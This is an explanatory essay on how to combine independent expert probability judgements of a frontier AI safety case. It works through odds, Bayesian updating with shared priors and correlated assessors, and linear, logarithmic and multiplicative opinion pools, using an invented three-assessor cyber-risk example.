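# Combining independent expert judgements of a safety case when no assessor can judge the others

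## Several assessors, one safety claim, and nobody to rank them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and in the last few years researchers and developers have begun to write them for the most capable AI systems. The argument usually draws on several specialisms, so whoever has to accept or reject it tends to consult several experts, who tend to disagree. Even if each expert gives a probability that the claim is true, someone still has to turn those probabilities into a decision. That would be much easier if someone knew how good each expert was, but often nobody does, or the others have no reason to accept the word of anyone who does.

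### From argument to decision

The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Under the older approach to assurance, manufacturers had to follow design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a firm could obey every rule without thinking hard about the safety of its own system. A safety case puts the burden on the developer, who may choose the methods but must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the system is considered unsafe until that argument is convincing.

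Buhl and colleagues describe three stages. The developer writes the case. A reviewer, inside or outside the firm, then checks whether the evidence supports the sub-claims and whether the sub-claims imply the conclusion, perhaps rerunning a few of the tests. Finally, a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, decides whether to build, deploy or license the system. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators license an operator only after approving its case. Among AI developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

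An assessor is an expert who reviews the case and states a probability that a claim in it is true. In *Safety Demonstration*, which covers digital control systems in nuclear plants, Hauge, Katta and colleagues (2018) allow assessors to come from the vendor, the utility, an independent third party or the regulator, provided they are not part of the project. These assessors can accept a claim, reject it or ask for more information. They record their confidence separately from the verdict, which is useful because two reviewers can both find a piece of evidence acceptable when one is certain and the other is close to guessing.

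Much depends on the review, because a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to conclude. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety".

### Three assessors and a cyber claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because the system lacks the ability to do serious harm. It divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer identifies the easiest ways the system might help an attacker, for instance by raising a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice hacker. The developer then uses practice tasks that stand in for such attacks to test how the system performs, both alone and as an aid to human volunteers. Novel attacks are harder because nobody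 can list them in advance, so the developer has to show that it will watch for them and respond in time.

The lowest-level claims in such an argument, called leaf claims, rest directly on evidence. One leaf claim is that the system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline on a set of tasks about finding software vulnerabilities. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses several defeaters for this claim. One is that a developer may not take its system offline when the emergency protocol requires it, because doing so loses money.

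Hardly anyone is expert in all of this, so suppose three people read the case separately and each assign a probability to the top claim (the figures here are invented). A security specialist, who knows attackers and their methods, gives 0.95. An evaluation specialist, who knows how to test AI systems and how tests can mislead, gives 0.90. A human-factors specialist, who studies how people behave around complex systems, gives 0.60, perhaps because they have thought longer than the others about executives who hesitate to switch off a profitable product.

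The assessor's 0.95 is a degree of belief that the safety claim is true. The claim is that the risk of a cyber catastrophe is below some acceptable level, so 0.95 does not mean a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues compare the number with confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun, and one in twenty such forecasts has failed in the past, then "sunny" is the forecast and 95 per cent is the confidence it deserves.

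Many people in the field would object to asking assessors for a number. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 held a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and one a positive view. Several doubted that a single figure could convey what an expert knows about a piece of evidence. The objection has force, but a yes-or-no verdict conveys even less. All three assessors here think the claim is more likely true than false, so a vote would record unanimous support and omit the one reservation on the panel.

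### Odds, evidence and error

Differences that matter for safety are hard to see in probabilities near 1 and easier to see in odds. The odds on a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.95 gives odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they equal zero when the probability is one half. Doubt is one minus the probability.

| Assessor | Probability | Doubt | Odds | Log-odds |
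|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialist | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 2.94 |
| Evaluation specialist | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Human-factors specialist | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

The first two assessors look close together at 0.95 and 0.90, yet one has twice the doubt of the other.

Odds also make it easy to follow what evidence does to an opinion. A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Let it be 0.5, which is odds of 1. Now the AI system fails a set of hacking exercises. Suppose it would fail them with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and with probability 0.2 if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these divided by the second, here 4, and Bayes' rule in its odds form says:

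new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 1 × 4 = 4, which correspond to a probability of 0.8. In log-odds, the multiplication becomes addition, so the exercises add ln 4, about 1.39, to the starting log-odds of zero.

An assessor is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match observed frequencies. For example, of the claims they consider 90 per cent likely, nine in ten turn out to be true.

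Two assessors are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one assessor's report does not help us predict the other's. If two reviewers each endorse a false claim one time in ten, and their errors are conditionally independent, both will endorse the same false claim one time in a hundred. If they instead rely on the same faulty test report, they may both be wrong nearly one time in ten, and the second endorsement then adds almost no evidence.

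Two competent people assessing a safe system ought to agree, so agreement alone does not show that they lack independence. Their independence depends on whether they would also have been wrong together.

### What a meta-expert would have to know

A decision-maker who has the three numbers might want another adviser, a meta-expert, who could judge the assessors. The meta-expert would need to know how well calibrated and how informative each assessor is, and how their errors are related. French's *Introduction to Expert Judgement*, a set of slides on the statistics of expert advice, lists much the same needs. The decision-maker has to allow for overconfidence, for correlation between the experts, and for correlation between the experts and the decision-maker, who may have read the same reports.

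Each kind of knowledge could change how to treat the human-factors specialist's 0.60. In the case of calibration, a meta-expert might know that the specialist is habitually pessimistic, and that nine in ten of the claims they rated at 0.60 turned out to be true. The meta-expert should then read the 0.60 as 0.90, and most of the panel's disagreement would disappear.

An assessor can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose that 60 per cent of claims of this kind are true and the specialist gives every one of them a probability of 0.60. The specialist is perfectly calibrated, but 0.60 is only the general rate and gives no information about this system in particular. An informative assessor moves away from the general rate, in the right direction, when the evidence differs from case to case.

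The meta-expert might know that the security and evaluation specialists both relied on the same test results, while the human-factors specialist looked at something else. The first two specialists' errors would then be related, so the panel would have closer to two independent opinions than three, one of them the dissenter's.

A decision-maker can't tell from the numbers 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 which of these stories is true. If the decision-maker requires a probability of at least 0.90 to accept the case, the security specialist's opinion exceeds the threshold, the evaluation specialist's just meets it and the human-factors specialist's falls well short, so the verdict depends on how far to trust each of them. The industry has no agreed threshold either. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI lacks standards like those for car electronics and aircraft software, which set how much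 assurance a given level of risk requires.

### Why there may be nobody to ask

The assessors' specialisms barely overlap. A security specialist can tell whether another security specialist has missed an obvious attack, but cannot judge a forecast of how managers will behave in an emergency in the same way. A generalist who knew all three fields well enough to mark everyone's work would make the panel mostly unnecessary. Even knowing each field separately would not be enough to tell how the assessors' errors are related. That also requires recognising when an assumption in the security analysis and another in the test design come from the same source.

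Someone who doesn't understand an expert's field can still judge the expert by track record, for example by counting how often a weather forecaster was right. But safety claims seldom produce such a record. Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, argues that nobody should trust a particular expert's judgement in advance without a convincing reason, such as relevant experience together with a history of accurate judgements in similar circumstances. He observes that safety arguments do not commonly include such reasons, and he believes that in many important applications any reasons given would not hold up.

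In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand or more people. A system with a hundred times that risk would still have a 99.99 per cent chance of going ten years without such an event, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence of which assessor was right. If the decision-maker rejects the case, the system never enters use and there is no outcome to compare with the assessors' judgements.

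This gap in what anyone can show does not mean the experts' judgement is bad. Strigini grants that the experts may be very accurate, and that psychologists have found some groups of experts to be routinely good at handling uncertainty. The worry is unearned confidence. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, note that using experts, using several of them and applying a formal technique to their answers each make people more confident in a safety analysis, and they ask whether the judgements justify that confidence.

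People who know enough to rank the assessors often have a stake in the result. The developer knows the system best and wants the case to pass. Barrett and colleagues describe the writing of a safety case as a setting for motivated reasoning, in which people aim at a conclusion they already favour, and a developer who ranks the assessors faces the same temptation. A rival firm may want the case to fail, and a regulator may have earlier approvals to defend. An outsider with no ties to anyone tends to have less hands-on knowledge of the technology. The assessors have a stake too, since one who rates the other two is in effect setting the weight of his or her own opinion. An interested judge can be right, but those who lose by the ranking have a ready reason to reject it.

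### Who is in the dark, and about whom

This section has so far assumed that nobody can judge the assessors, but the problem has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the assessors cannot judge one another but the decision-maker can judge them. For example, the head of a review office may have commissioned the same three people for years, mostly on smaller claims that later tests settled. She cannot check their reasoning any better than they can check each other's, but she knows that one of them tends to be cautious and that two of them trained in the same laboratory. That may be enough for her to combine their judgements. In the stronger form, the decision-maker has no such history with the assessors and no credible adviser who has one.

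It also matters who makes the decision. *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement* recounts that in 1985 French distinguished the expert problem from the group decision problem. In the expert problem, a panel advises an outside decision-maker. In the group decision problem, the members must decide together, and if they cannot judge one another, they have no outsider to do it for them. He added a "textbook problem", in which the experts report for readers whose decisions nobody yet knows.

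A panel may try to avoid ranking its assessors by having them discuss the case. In combination by discussion, the assessors exchange reasons and settle on a shared view, whereas in combination by formula, each states a number alone and a rule turns the numbers into one. Discussion can share evidence that some assessors lack. The security specialist, for example, may not know about the shutdown problem. But discussion still gives the opinions unequal weight, because some people will give way and others will not, for reasons that may include rank or fluency. Nobody writes these weights down, while those in a formula can be inspected.

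Some procedures mix the two. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Barrett and colleagues tried a version in which 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the experts. They stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the answers were close enough, and then used a formula that gave more weight to the instances whose answers had varied least between rounds. The formula uses steadiness as a substitute for knowing who is reliable, so a stubborn assessor would score the same as a well-informed one.

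### Six answers

In *Aggregating predictions from experts*, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) survey the research on combining expert predictions and report that no normative theory of how to do it has been established. There are several rival answers, six of which are relevant to a panel without a meta-expert.

In a supra-Bayesian method, one decision-maker treats the assessors' stated probabilities as data and updates on them by Bayes' rule. Hartley and French, in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, offer a version that first groups the experts into clusters. A pool is a formula, such as a weighted average, that combines the probabilities into one, with weights that set how much each assessor's opinion counts. Another approach bases the weights on the assessors' scores on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Where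 no such questions exist, the analyst can try to infer who is expert from the pattern of the assessors' answers. A more defensive approach picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall against a pooler who knows exactly how the assessors' information arose. The last approach leaves the opinions unmerged and represents them as a credal set, which is a set of probabilities used in place of a single number.

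## Treating the opinions as data for one decision-maker

An assessor's stated probability is an observation, much like a test result. The security specialist gave 0.95 but might have given 0.40, and that answer depends partly on whether the system is safe. In a supra-Bayesian method, the decision-maker works out how much more likely the three assessors' reports would be if the claim were true than if it were false. She then uses that ratio to update her own prior, as she would after a failed hacking exercise.

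### The case for Bayes' rule

The argument for this method is that a coherent decision-maker's prior and her beliefs about the panel already determine her answer. Suppose she gives the safety claim a prior probability of 0.5 and thinks the panel is twice as likely to report 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. Her odds after hearing the reports are 1 × 2 = 2, a probability of 0.67. If she instead adopts the average of the three reports, 0.82, she contradicts her own beliefs about the panel. If those beliefs are wrong, she should correct them and apply Bayes' rule again.

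The decision-maker can also use anything she knows about the assessors. If one of them is habitually pessimistic, or two trained together, that changes how likely she finds their reports, and therefore her final opinion. That opinion is her own. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* that the usual procedures for combining experts' opinions produce a probability distribution that no real individual holds, which is awkward if someone later has to defend it.

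In *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), Morris presented what he called the first theory of using experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. The decision-maker writes down what she knows about an expert and uses it to update her own opinion in light of the expert's. The sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), derived a multiplicative rule for several experts. Morris also proved there that a single composite probability can express everything a panel jointly knows, and that the decision-maker should treat it as the report of one calibrated expert.

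### Independent assessors with a shared starting point

The simplest version of the rule assumes that the decision-maker and the assessors all start from the same prior odds, O₀. It also assumes that each assessor is calibrated, in the sense that the decision-maker would adopt their odds as her own if she heard nobody else. Let assessor i state odds Oᵢ. By Bayes' rule, her new odds after hearing that assessor alone are O₀ times the likelihood ratio of the report, so

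likelihood ratio of report i = Oᵢ / O₀

If the assessors are conditionally independent, she can multiply these ratios together. For n assessors,

posterior odds = O₀ × (O₁/O₀) × … × (Oₙ/O₀) = (O₁ × … × Oₙ) / O₀ⁿ⁻¹

Each stated opinion already includes the shared prior, so simply multiplying the opinions would count the prior n times. The division removes the extra n−1 copies. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derive a product formula for conditionally independent experts. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the rule above in log-odds and notes that expositions often neglect the prior term.

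The three assessors' odds of 19, 9 and 1.5 multiply to 256.5, but the combined odds also depend heavily on everyone's prior odds.

| Shared prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 256.5 | 0.996 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 256.5/16 = 16.0 | 0.941 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 256.5/81 = 3.2 | 0.76 |

The reports are the same in every row, but the doubt in the last row is about sixty times that in the first. The results also look out of order, because a more favourable prior leads to a less favourable result.

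A report is evidence only to the extent that it differs from the assessor's starting probability. If everyone began at 0.5, the human-factors specialist's 0.60 is mild evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If everyone began at 0.9, the specialist became much less confident after reading the case, and the ratio is 1.5/9, or six to one against the claim. The evaluation specialist's 0.90 is then not evidence either way, and the security specialist's 0.95 has a ratio of only 19/9, or about 2.1. On balance, the panel has found reasons for concern, even though all three members still think the claim is more likely true than false.

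So the decision-maker has to know what the assessors believed before they saw the evidence, and none of these three has told her. A common prior is also a strong assumption for people from different fields. If their priors differ, she can divide each assessor's stated odds by that assessor's own prior odds, then multiply her prior odds by all the results. She could ask for the priors, but someone who has already read a safety case may struggle to reconstruct what they thought beforehand, and may never have had an opinion about this particular system.

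Her own prior can also cause trouble. Morris proved that, for a single calibrated expert on a continuous quantity, the decision-maker should multiply the expert's assessment by her prior. If we apply this to a yes-or-no claim, a prior of 0.8 and a report of 0.90 give odds of 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, a probability of 0.97. The shared-prior rule gives 0.90, because with one assessor she adopts the report. The right answer depends on where her 0.8 came from. If it rests on background that the assessor also used, multiplying counts that background twice, but if she knows something the assessor doesn't, the shared-prior rule discards that information. Kahn solves this by using a reference prior for the common background and entering the decision-maker's private knowledge as one more expert's report. With a reference prior of 0.5, this gives odds of 36 to 1 again.

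"Calibrated" therefore describes how an expert's report relates to a particular decision-maker's beliefs here, rather than to observed frequencies. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, notes that the statistician Dennis Lindley called an expert "probability calibrated" for a particular listener when the listener's updated probability matches the report. French (1986), in *Calibration and the Expert Problem*, suggests that nobody can usefully define calibration independently of the decision-maker. Imagine that a specialist with an excellent record gives a probability of 0.95, but the decision-maker has just learned that the developer rewrote the emergency protocol after the specialist finished reading. She shouldn't adopt 0.95, because even a spotless track record would give her only part of what she needs to apply the rule.

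### Where the weights come from

Real assessors may be biased, overconfident and dependent on one another. Kahn deals with these faults by building on French and Lindley's models from the early 1980s, which treat experts' log-odds as draws from a normal distribution.

Take one assessor. Let x be the distance they have moved from the prior, in log-odds, after the decision-maker has subtracted any bias, meaning a constant lean towards or against claims. Suppose that x would vary around a mean of m if the claim were true and around −m if it were false, with the same variance s² (a measure of spread) in both cases. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

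[(x + m)² − (x − m)²] / 2s² = (2m/s²) × x

So the decision-maker multiplies the assessor's movement by a weight of 2m/s² and adds the result to her prior log-odds. A weight of 1 means that she takes the report at face value. An overconfident assessor's reports vary more than their information justifies, which makes s² large and the weight less than 1. With a prior of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5, she treats the security specialist's 0.95 as 0.81. She corrects any bias first. If the human-factors specialist's 0.60 should be 0.90, their bias is −1.79 in log-odds, so she adds 1.79 to the report before weighting it.

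For several assessors, the weights are w = 2Σ⁻¹m, where m is the list of the assessors' means and Σ is a covariance matrix. The matrix holds each assessor's variance and how much each pair's reports vary together, given the truth of the claim. The decision-maker adds up the weighted movements. The result is a logarithmic pool, one of the fixed formulas for combining opinions, but with weights she has derived from her beliefs about the assessors.

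If the assessors are unbiased and calibrated, with equal spread and the same correlation r between every pair, each weight simplifies to 1/(1+(n−1)r). With a prior of 0.5, the prior log-odds are zero, so she adds the stated log-odds and divides by 1+(n−1)r. The three assessors' log-odds sum to 5.55. Dividing by 1 when r = 0 gives a probability of 0.996, dividing by 2 when r = 0.5 gives 0.941, and dividing by 3 when r = 1 gives 0.864. For other priors, she sums the assessors' shifts from the prior log-odds, divides by the same number, and adds the result to the prior log-odds.

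| Shared prior | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.941 | 0.864 |
| 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.889 | 0.864 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.842 | 0.864 |

In the bottom row, by contrast, higher correlation makes the system look safer. When everyone began at 0.9, the panel's combined evidence counted against the claim, and correlation shrinks that evidence. A decision-maker who assumes a high correlation out of caution may therefore reach a less cautious answer. In the last column, the prior drops out and the answer is the average of the stated log-odds. That column is a limiting case, because perfectly correlated assessors who matched this description would all have given the same number.

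Correlation also limits how much a bigger panel can achieve. On Kahn's measure of accuracy, n such assessors are worth n/(1+(n−1)r) independent ones, which approaches 1/r as the panel grows. If r = 0.5, three assessors are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and no panel is worth more than two. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives a similar result for numerical estimates, where a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) reports that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

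Kahn ran simulations that show how a wrong guess about correlation affects combined forecasts. He generated three sets of 500 yes-or-no events with ten calibrated experts, setting the correlation at 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and scored the combined forecasts by the probability they gave to the actual outcomes. The rule for independent experts matched the full normal model when the correlation was zero, but its scores fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. A plain average of the probabilities did significantly worse than the full model at low correlations and about as well at 0.5. The simulated experts fit the normal model exactly, so these results are little evidence of how well the model suits real people.

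In a real panel, some pairs of experts will have more closely correlated opinions than others. Suppose the security and evaluation specialists relied on the same test results and their opinions have a correlation of 0.8, while the human-factors specialist, who dissents, is independent of both. The first two get weights of about 0.56 each, and the dissenter keeps a weight of 1. The result is 0.963 with a prior of 0.5 and 0.69 with a prior of 0.9, which is lower than any figure in the table.

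It is sometimes easier to work with the shared evidence directly. If the security and evaluation specialists both started at even odds and read a test report with a likelihood ratio of 6, the decision-maker can multiply their odds of 19 and 9 and divide by 6, so that the report counts once. That gives odds of 28.5 instead of 171. Multiplying by the dissenter's odds of 1.5 gives about 43, or a probability of 0.977. This is the same correction as for the shared prior, but the decision-maker can make it only if she knows what the two specialists read and how much it changed their odds. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses the effect of shared information in more general settings.

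Weights can be negative. If two assessors have equal spread and one has half the other's mean, the weaker assessor's weight falls below zero once their correlation exceeds 0.5. The weaker report is then useful mainly because it indicates the direction of their shared error, so the decision-maker should subtract some of it. Given the assumptions, this is correct, but it means an assessor's confidence in the system can count against the system, which may be awkward to explain to the assessor.

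Using a normal distribution is also an assumption. Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, illustrated the advantages of the t-distribution for combining several people's estimates of a quantity. It has heavier tails than the normal, so a decision-maker who uses it treats extreme errors as more likely.

### Thirteen numbers for three assessors

To apply the normal model, the decision-maker needs a prior, and for each assessor a bias, a mean and a variance. She also needs a correlation for each pair. For n assessors that makes

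1 + 3n + n(n−1)/2

quantities, which is 13 for three assessors, 26 for five and 76 for ten. Kahn shows that the assessors' accuracy matters only relative to one another, which saves one. If she thinks that spreads and correlations might differ between true and false claims, three assessors require 19. Without the normal curve, the numbers explode. Even if assessors round to the nearest tenth, three of them can return 1,331 different sets of answers, and she needs a probability for each set if the claim is true and another if it is false.

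To use the rule for independent assessors, the decision-maker had to choose a prior and also set three biases and three correlations to zero and three calibration weights to one. A meta-expert would know the true values, so the obvious objection is that the method assumes there is a meta-expert when the panel doesn't have one.

Roussos raises four related objections, using the example of someone who opens a weather app and reads that London has a 30 per cent chance of a hurricane on Thursday. They have never thought about London hurricanes, yet the theory requires them to have had a prior for the hurricane and for that exact forecast. No one could have such priors for every expert and every possible report. It is also unclear why a layperson's ignorant prior should influence the answer at all. Finally, the forecaster's 30 per cent affects the listener's opinion only indirectly, through the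 listener's views on how likely the forecaster was to give that figure.

Bayesians reply that a rational person might reach the right beliefs without calculating them, just as people catch balls without doing trigonometry. Roussos accepts that this may work for a theory that only evaluates people's beliefs from outside, but he wants guidance for someone who has to work out what to believe. A regulator is in a worse position than Roussos's layperson because she will probably have to publish her reasons. Bayesians answer the last objection by saying that the number is only part of what the decision-maker has learned, and that she should also respond to who reported it and in what circumstances. This seems right for the human-factors specialist's 0.60, which could be good or bad news depending on the specialist.

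A better reply to the meta-expert objection is that the method requires beliefs, and a decision-maker can have beliefs without being an expert on experts. If her best guess is that the correlation is about 0.4, she can use 0.4. This is a good answer for a private decision, or for the head of a review office who has worked with the same assessors for years. But in the hardest cases, nobody else has a reason to accept her numbers. If a developer loses a licence because of her guess about the correlation, the developer can offer a different guess under which the system passes, and the decision-maker has no evidence that hers is better.

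Hartley and French say that practitioners have used Bayesian methods less than opinion pools because Bayesian methods are too sensitive to their inputs and hard to implement, mainly due to the likelihood.

### Attempts to manage with less

A decision-maker can also specify less. Genest and Schervish consider one who has settled only the expected values of the reports, not their full probability distribution. If she also wants her updating formula to satisfy a certain consistency condition, Bayes' theorem leads to a weighted average of her own prior and the reports. She no longer needs a probability for every combination of answers, but she still has to judge the assessors when she chooses the weights, because each weight expresses how far her opinion should move when that assessor's report moves. With a prior of 0.5 and a weight of a quarter on the prior and on each report, the example gives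 0.74, far below the 0.996 that assuming independence gave from the same prior.

Another response is to use a prior that contains as little information as possible. Hartley and French distinguish a real decision-maker with her own prior from studies that aim to find what a "rational scientist" would believe given the experts' statements. In such studies, the analyst uses an uninformative prior so that the knowledge comes from the experts. This is attractive when the decision-maker knows little, but a prior of 0.5 is not neutral in the rule for independent assessors, because it assumes that they started at even odds. If they started at 0.9, using 0.5 gives a combined probability of 0.996 instead of 0.76.

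A prior can also be uninformative in more than one way. Suppose the safety claim is that the annual chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million, the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over all annual chances from 0 to 1 gives that claim a probability of one in ten million, while someone who spreads it evenly over "true" and "false" gives it 0.5. If the rule for independent assessors starts from one in ten million, it makes the claim practically certain, because an assessor who moved from there to even 0.60 must have seen overwhelming evidence. Nobody should believe that result, which comes from a prior that was supposed to be harmless.

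The decision-maker could also try to learn about the assessors from data. Hartley and French do this with seed questions, which have known numerical answers. For each question, an expert gives a median and a lower and upper limit, and the analyst estimates how much to stretch that expert's intervals to fit the answers. If an expert gives a median of 20 with limits of 15 and 30, a stretching factor of 2 on both sides moves the limits to 10 and 40. Before this adjustment, the analyst groups experts whose medians on the seed questions lie close together. The groups allow for dependence between experts, so nobody has to state a correlation for every pair. Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020), in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, go further and let an expert's bias vary with the true value of the quantity.

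Where suitable seed questions exist, they remove much of the need for a meta-expert, because anyone can check the answers. Hartley and French assume that an expert has the same bias on the seed questions as on the real ones, so the two kinds of question must be similar. They also report a dispute about whether the decision-maker should adjust experts' answers. Adjusting them may make the experts less accountable for what they said, but leaving them alone may mean that the decision-maker wilfully ignores what she knows. In a safety review, an assessor who gave 0.95 might well object if the record showed 0.81.

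Wilson and colleagues try to do without seed questions by using a hierarchical model, in which experts' probabilities scatter around a value for their group, and the groups' values scatter around an overall probability. The decision-maker needs a prior for the overall probability, which can be uniform, and priors for the scatter within and between groups. She groups the experts by reading the reasons they gave. This takes some judgement, but less than a meta-expert would need, because an outsider can often see that two people cite the same test even if she can't tell whether the test was any good.

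One example of the model uses synthetic probabilities for the failure of a pump in a water pumping station during a flood. Eight of the ten experts form one group and give probabilities between 0.33 and 0.49, while the other two give 0.09 and 0.11. The simple average is 0.35. The model gives 0.30, because it prevents the larger group from dominating the result through numbers alone. The result stays close to the decision-maker's own prior when the priors for the scatter imply that reports scatter widely, but her prior hardly matters when they imply little scatter.

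Some evidence suggests that standard settings can work. Wilson and colleagues applied their version for numerical quantities, without grouping the experts, to 45 expert studies collected at Delft University of Technology. They estimated a 0.999 probability that it scores better on average than equal weighting, but only a 0.66 probability that it beats weights from seed questions. Those studies concerned quantities with known values, whereas a safety panel gives probabilities for a single claim that may never be shown true or false.

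Wilson and colleagues interpret the hierarchical model's result as an estimate of what the population of experts believes, and some of the decision-maker's uncertainty remains however many experts she asks. Given probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, such a model will return a figure within their range or between them and the prior, and nothing close to 0.996. This seemingly sensible result follows from the assumption that experts' probabilities centre on the true one. If the whole profession trusts a faulty test, the model's estimate will reproduce the profession's mistake.

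Treating the assessors as exchangeable comes closest to meeting the objection. Assessors are exchangeable for a decision-maker if swapping their names would make no difference to what she expects of them. She can hold this view even if she is sure that one of them is much better than the others, as long as she has no idea which. She then weights them equally because she doesn't know who is better, so she doesn't have to rank them. Kahn's formula for this case combines the assessors' calibration and correlation into a single common weight, so she needs only that weight, a prior and a common bias instead of 13 numbers.

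Exchangeability does not determine how large the common weight should be, though, and the decision-maker can't work it out from three reports. Hartley and French say that early Bayesian models, which treated experts as completely exchangeable and ignored calibration, often produced very narrow, badly overconfident distributions. And if she knows that two of the assessors worked from the same test results, she can't treat all three as exchangeable.

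She can still work out what she would have to believe to accept the case. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the assessors are unbiased, calibrated and equally correlated. With a shared prior of 0.5, the claim passes if r is below about 0.76. With a prior of 0.8, it passes only if r is below about 0.36, and with a prior of 0.9 it fails at every value of r. The assessors could settle the question of the prior by writing down their own before they open the safety case, but they can't do the same for r because none of them knows how the others would have gone wrong.

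## Combining opinions by a fixed formula

A panel can avoid arguing about anyone's private guesses by choosing a formula before the assessors report. The members then have to defend the formula, but not their beliefs about the human-factors specialist. They can point out, for example, that it returns 0.90 when every assessor gives 0.90, which seems reasonable whoever sits on the panel.

In the axiomatic method, the panel writes down requirements, called axioms, and looks for formulas that satisfy them. Dietrich and List (2014) use this method to compare pooling formulas in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. It is easier to argue about one requirement at a time than about a whole formula, but there may be no formula that satisfies every requirement. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, describe their own axioms as a wish list and say that no single formula works for every occasion.

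### Three pools

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. If Pᵢ(A) is assessor i's probability for an event A, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are non-negative and sum to 1, then

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

With a weight of one third each, the assessors' 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 give 0.817.

The logarithmic pool, also known as the geometric pool, multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. It works on possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. For each world ω,

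P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

where c is the number that makes the results sum to 1. A single claim has only two worlds, one where it is true and one where it is false. The pooled log-odds are then the weighted average of the assessors' log-odds. In the example this gives 0.864, which was also the Bayesian answer for perfectly correlated assessors.

The multiplicative pool has no weights but includes a fixed set of probabilities, P₀, called the calibrating function:

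P(ω) = c × P₀(ω) × P₁(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω)

Dietrich and List show that if the assessors started from a shared prior p, P₀ must be proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹, which makes this pool the same as the Bayesian rule for conditionally independent assessors.

| Reports | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative (prior 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.817 | 0.864 | 0.996 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
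| 0.95, 0.90, 0.001 | 0.617 | 0.357 | 0.146 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0 | 0.617 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

In a logarithmic pool, an assessor who reports 0 vetoes the claim, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. An assessor who reports 1 gives zero to "unsafe", which forces the panel to be certain that the system is safe, whatever the other two think. The veto is therefore less attractive in a safety review than it may sound. If one assessor reports 0 and another reports 1, the formula gives no result.

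Dietrich and List avoid the problem by allowing only probabilities above zero for every world. A panel could do the same by setting a lowest permitted answer, but the pooled result would then depend on where that limit is set. If the human-factors specialist wants to report zero, the logarithmic pool gives 0.545 when the lowest permitted answer is 0.01 and 0.357 when it is 0.001.

### What a panel might require

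Unanimity requires that if all the assessors hold the same opinions, the panel holds them too. If F is the pool and P₁ = … = Pₙ = Q, then F(P₁, …, Pₙ) = Q. The linear and logarithmic pools satisfy this, but the multiplicative pool doesn't, as the second row of the table shows.

Eventwise independence is the requirement that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the assessors' probabilities for that event. For each event A there must be some function D such that

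P(A) = D(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A))

This lets a panel deal with one question at a time, and it prevents anyone from changing an answer by adding other questions to the list.

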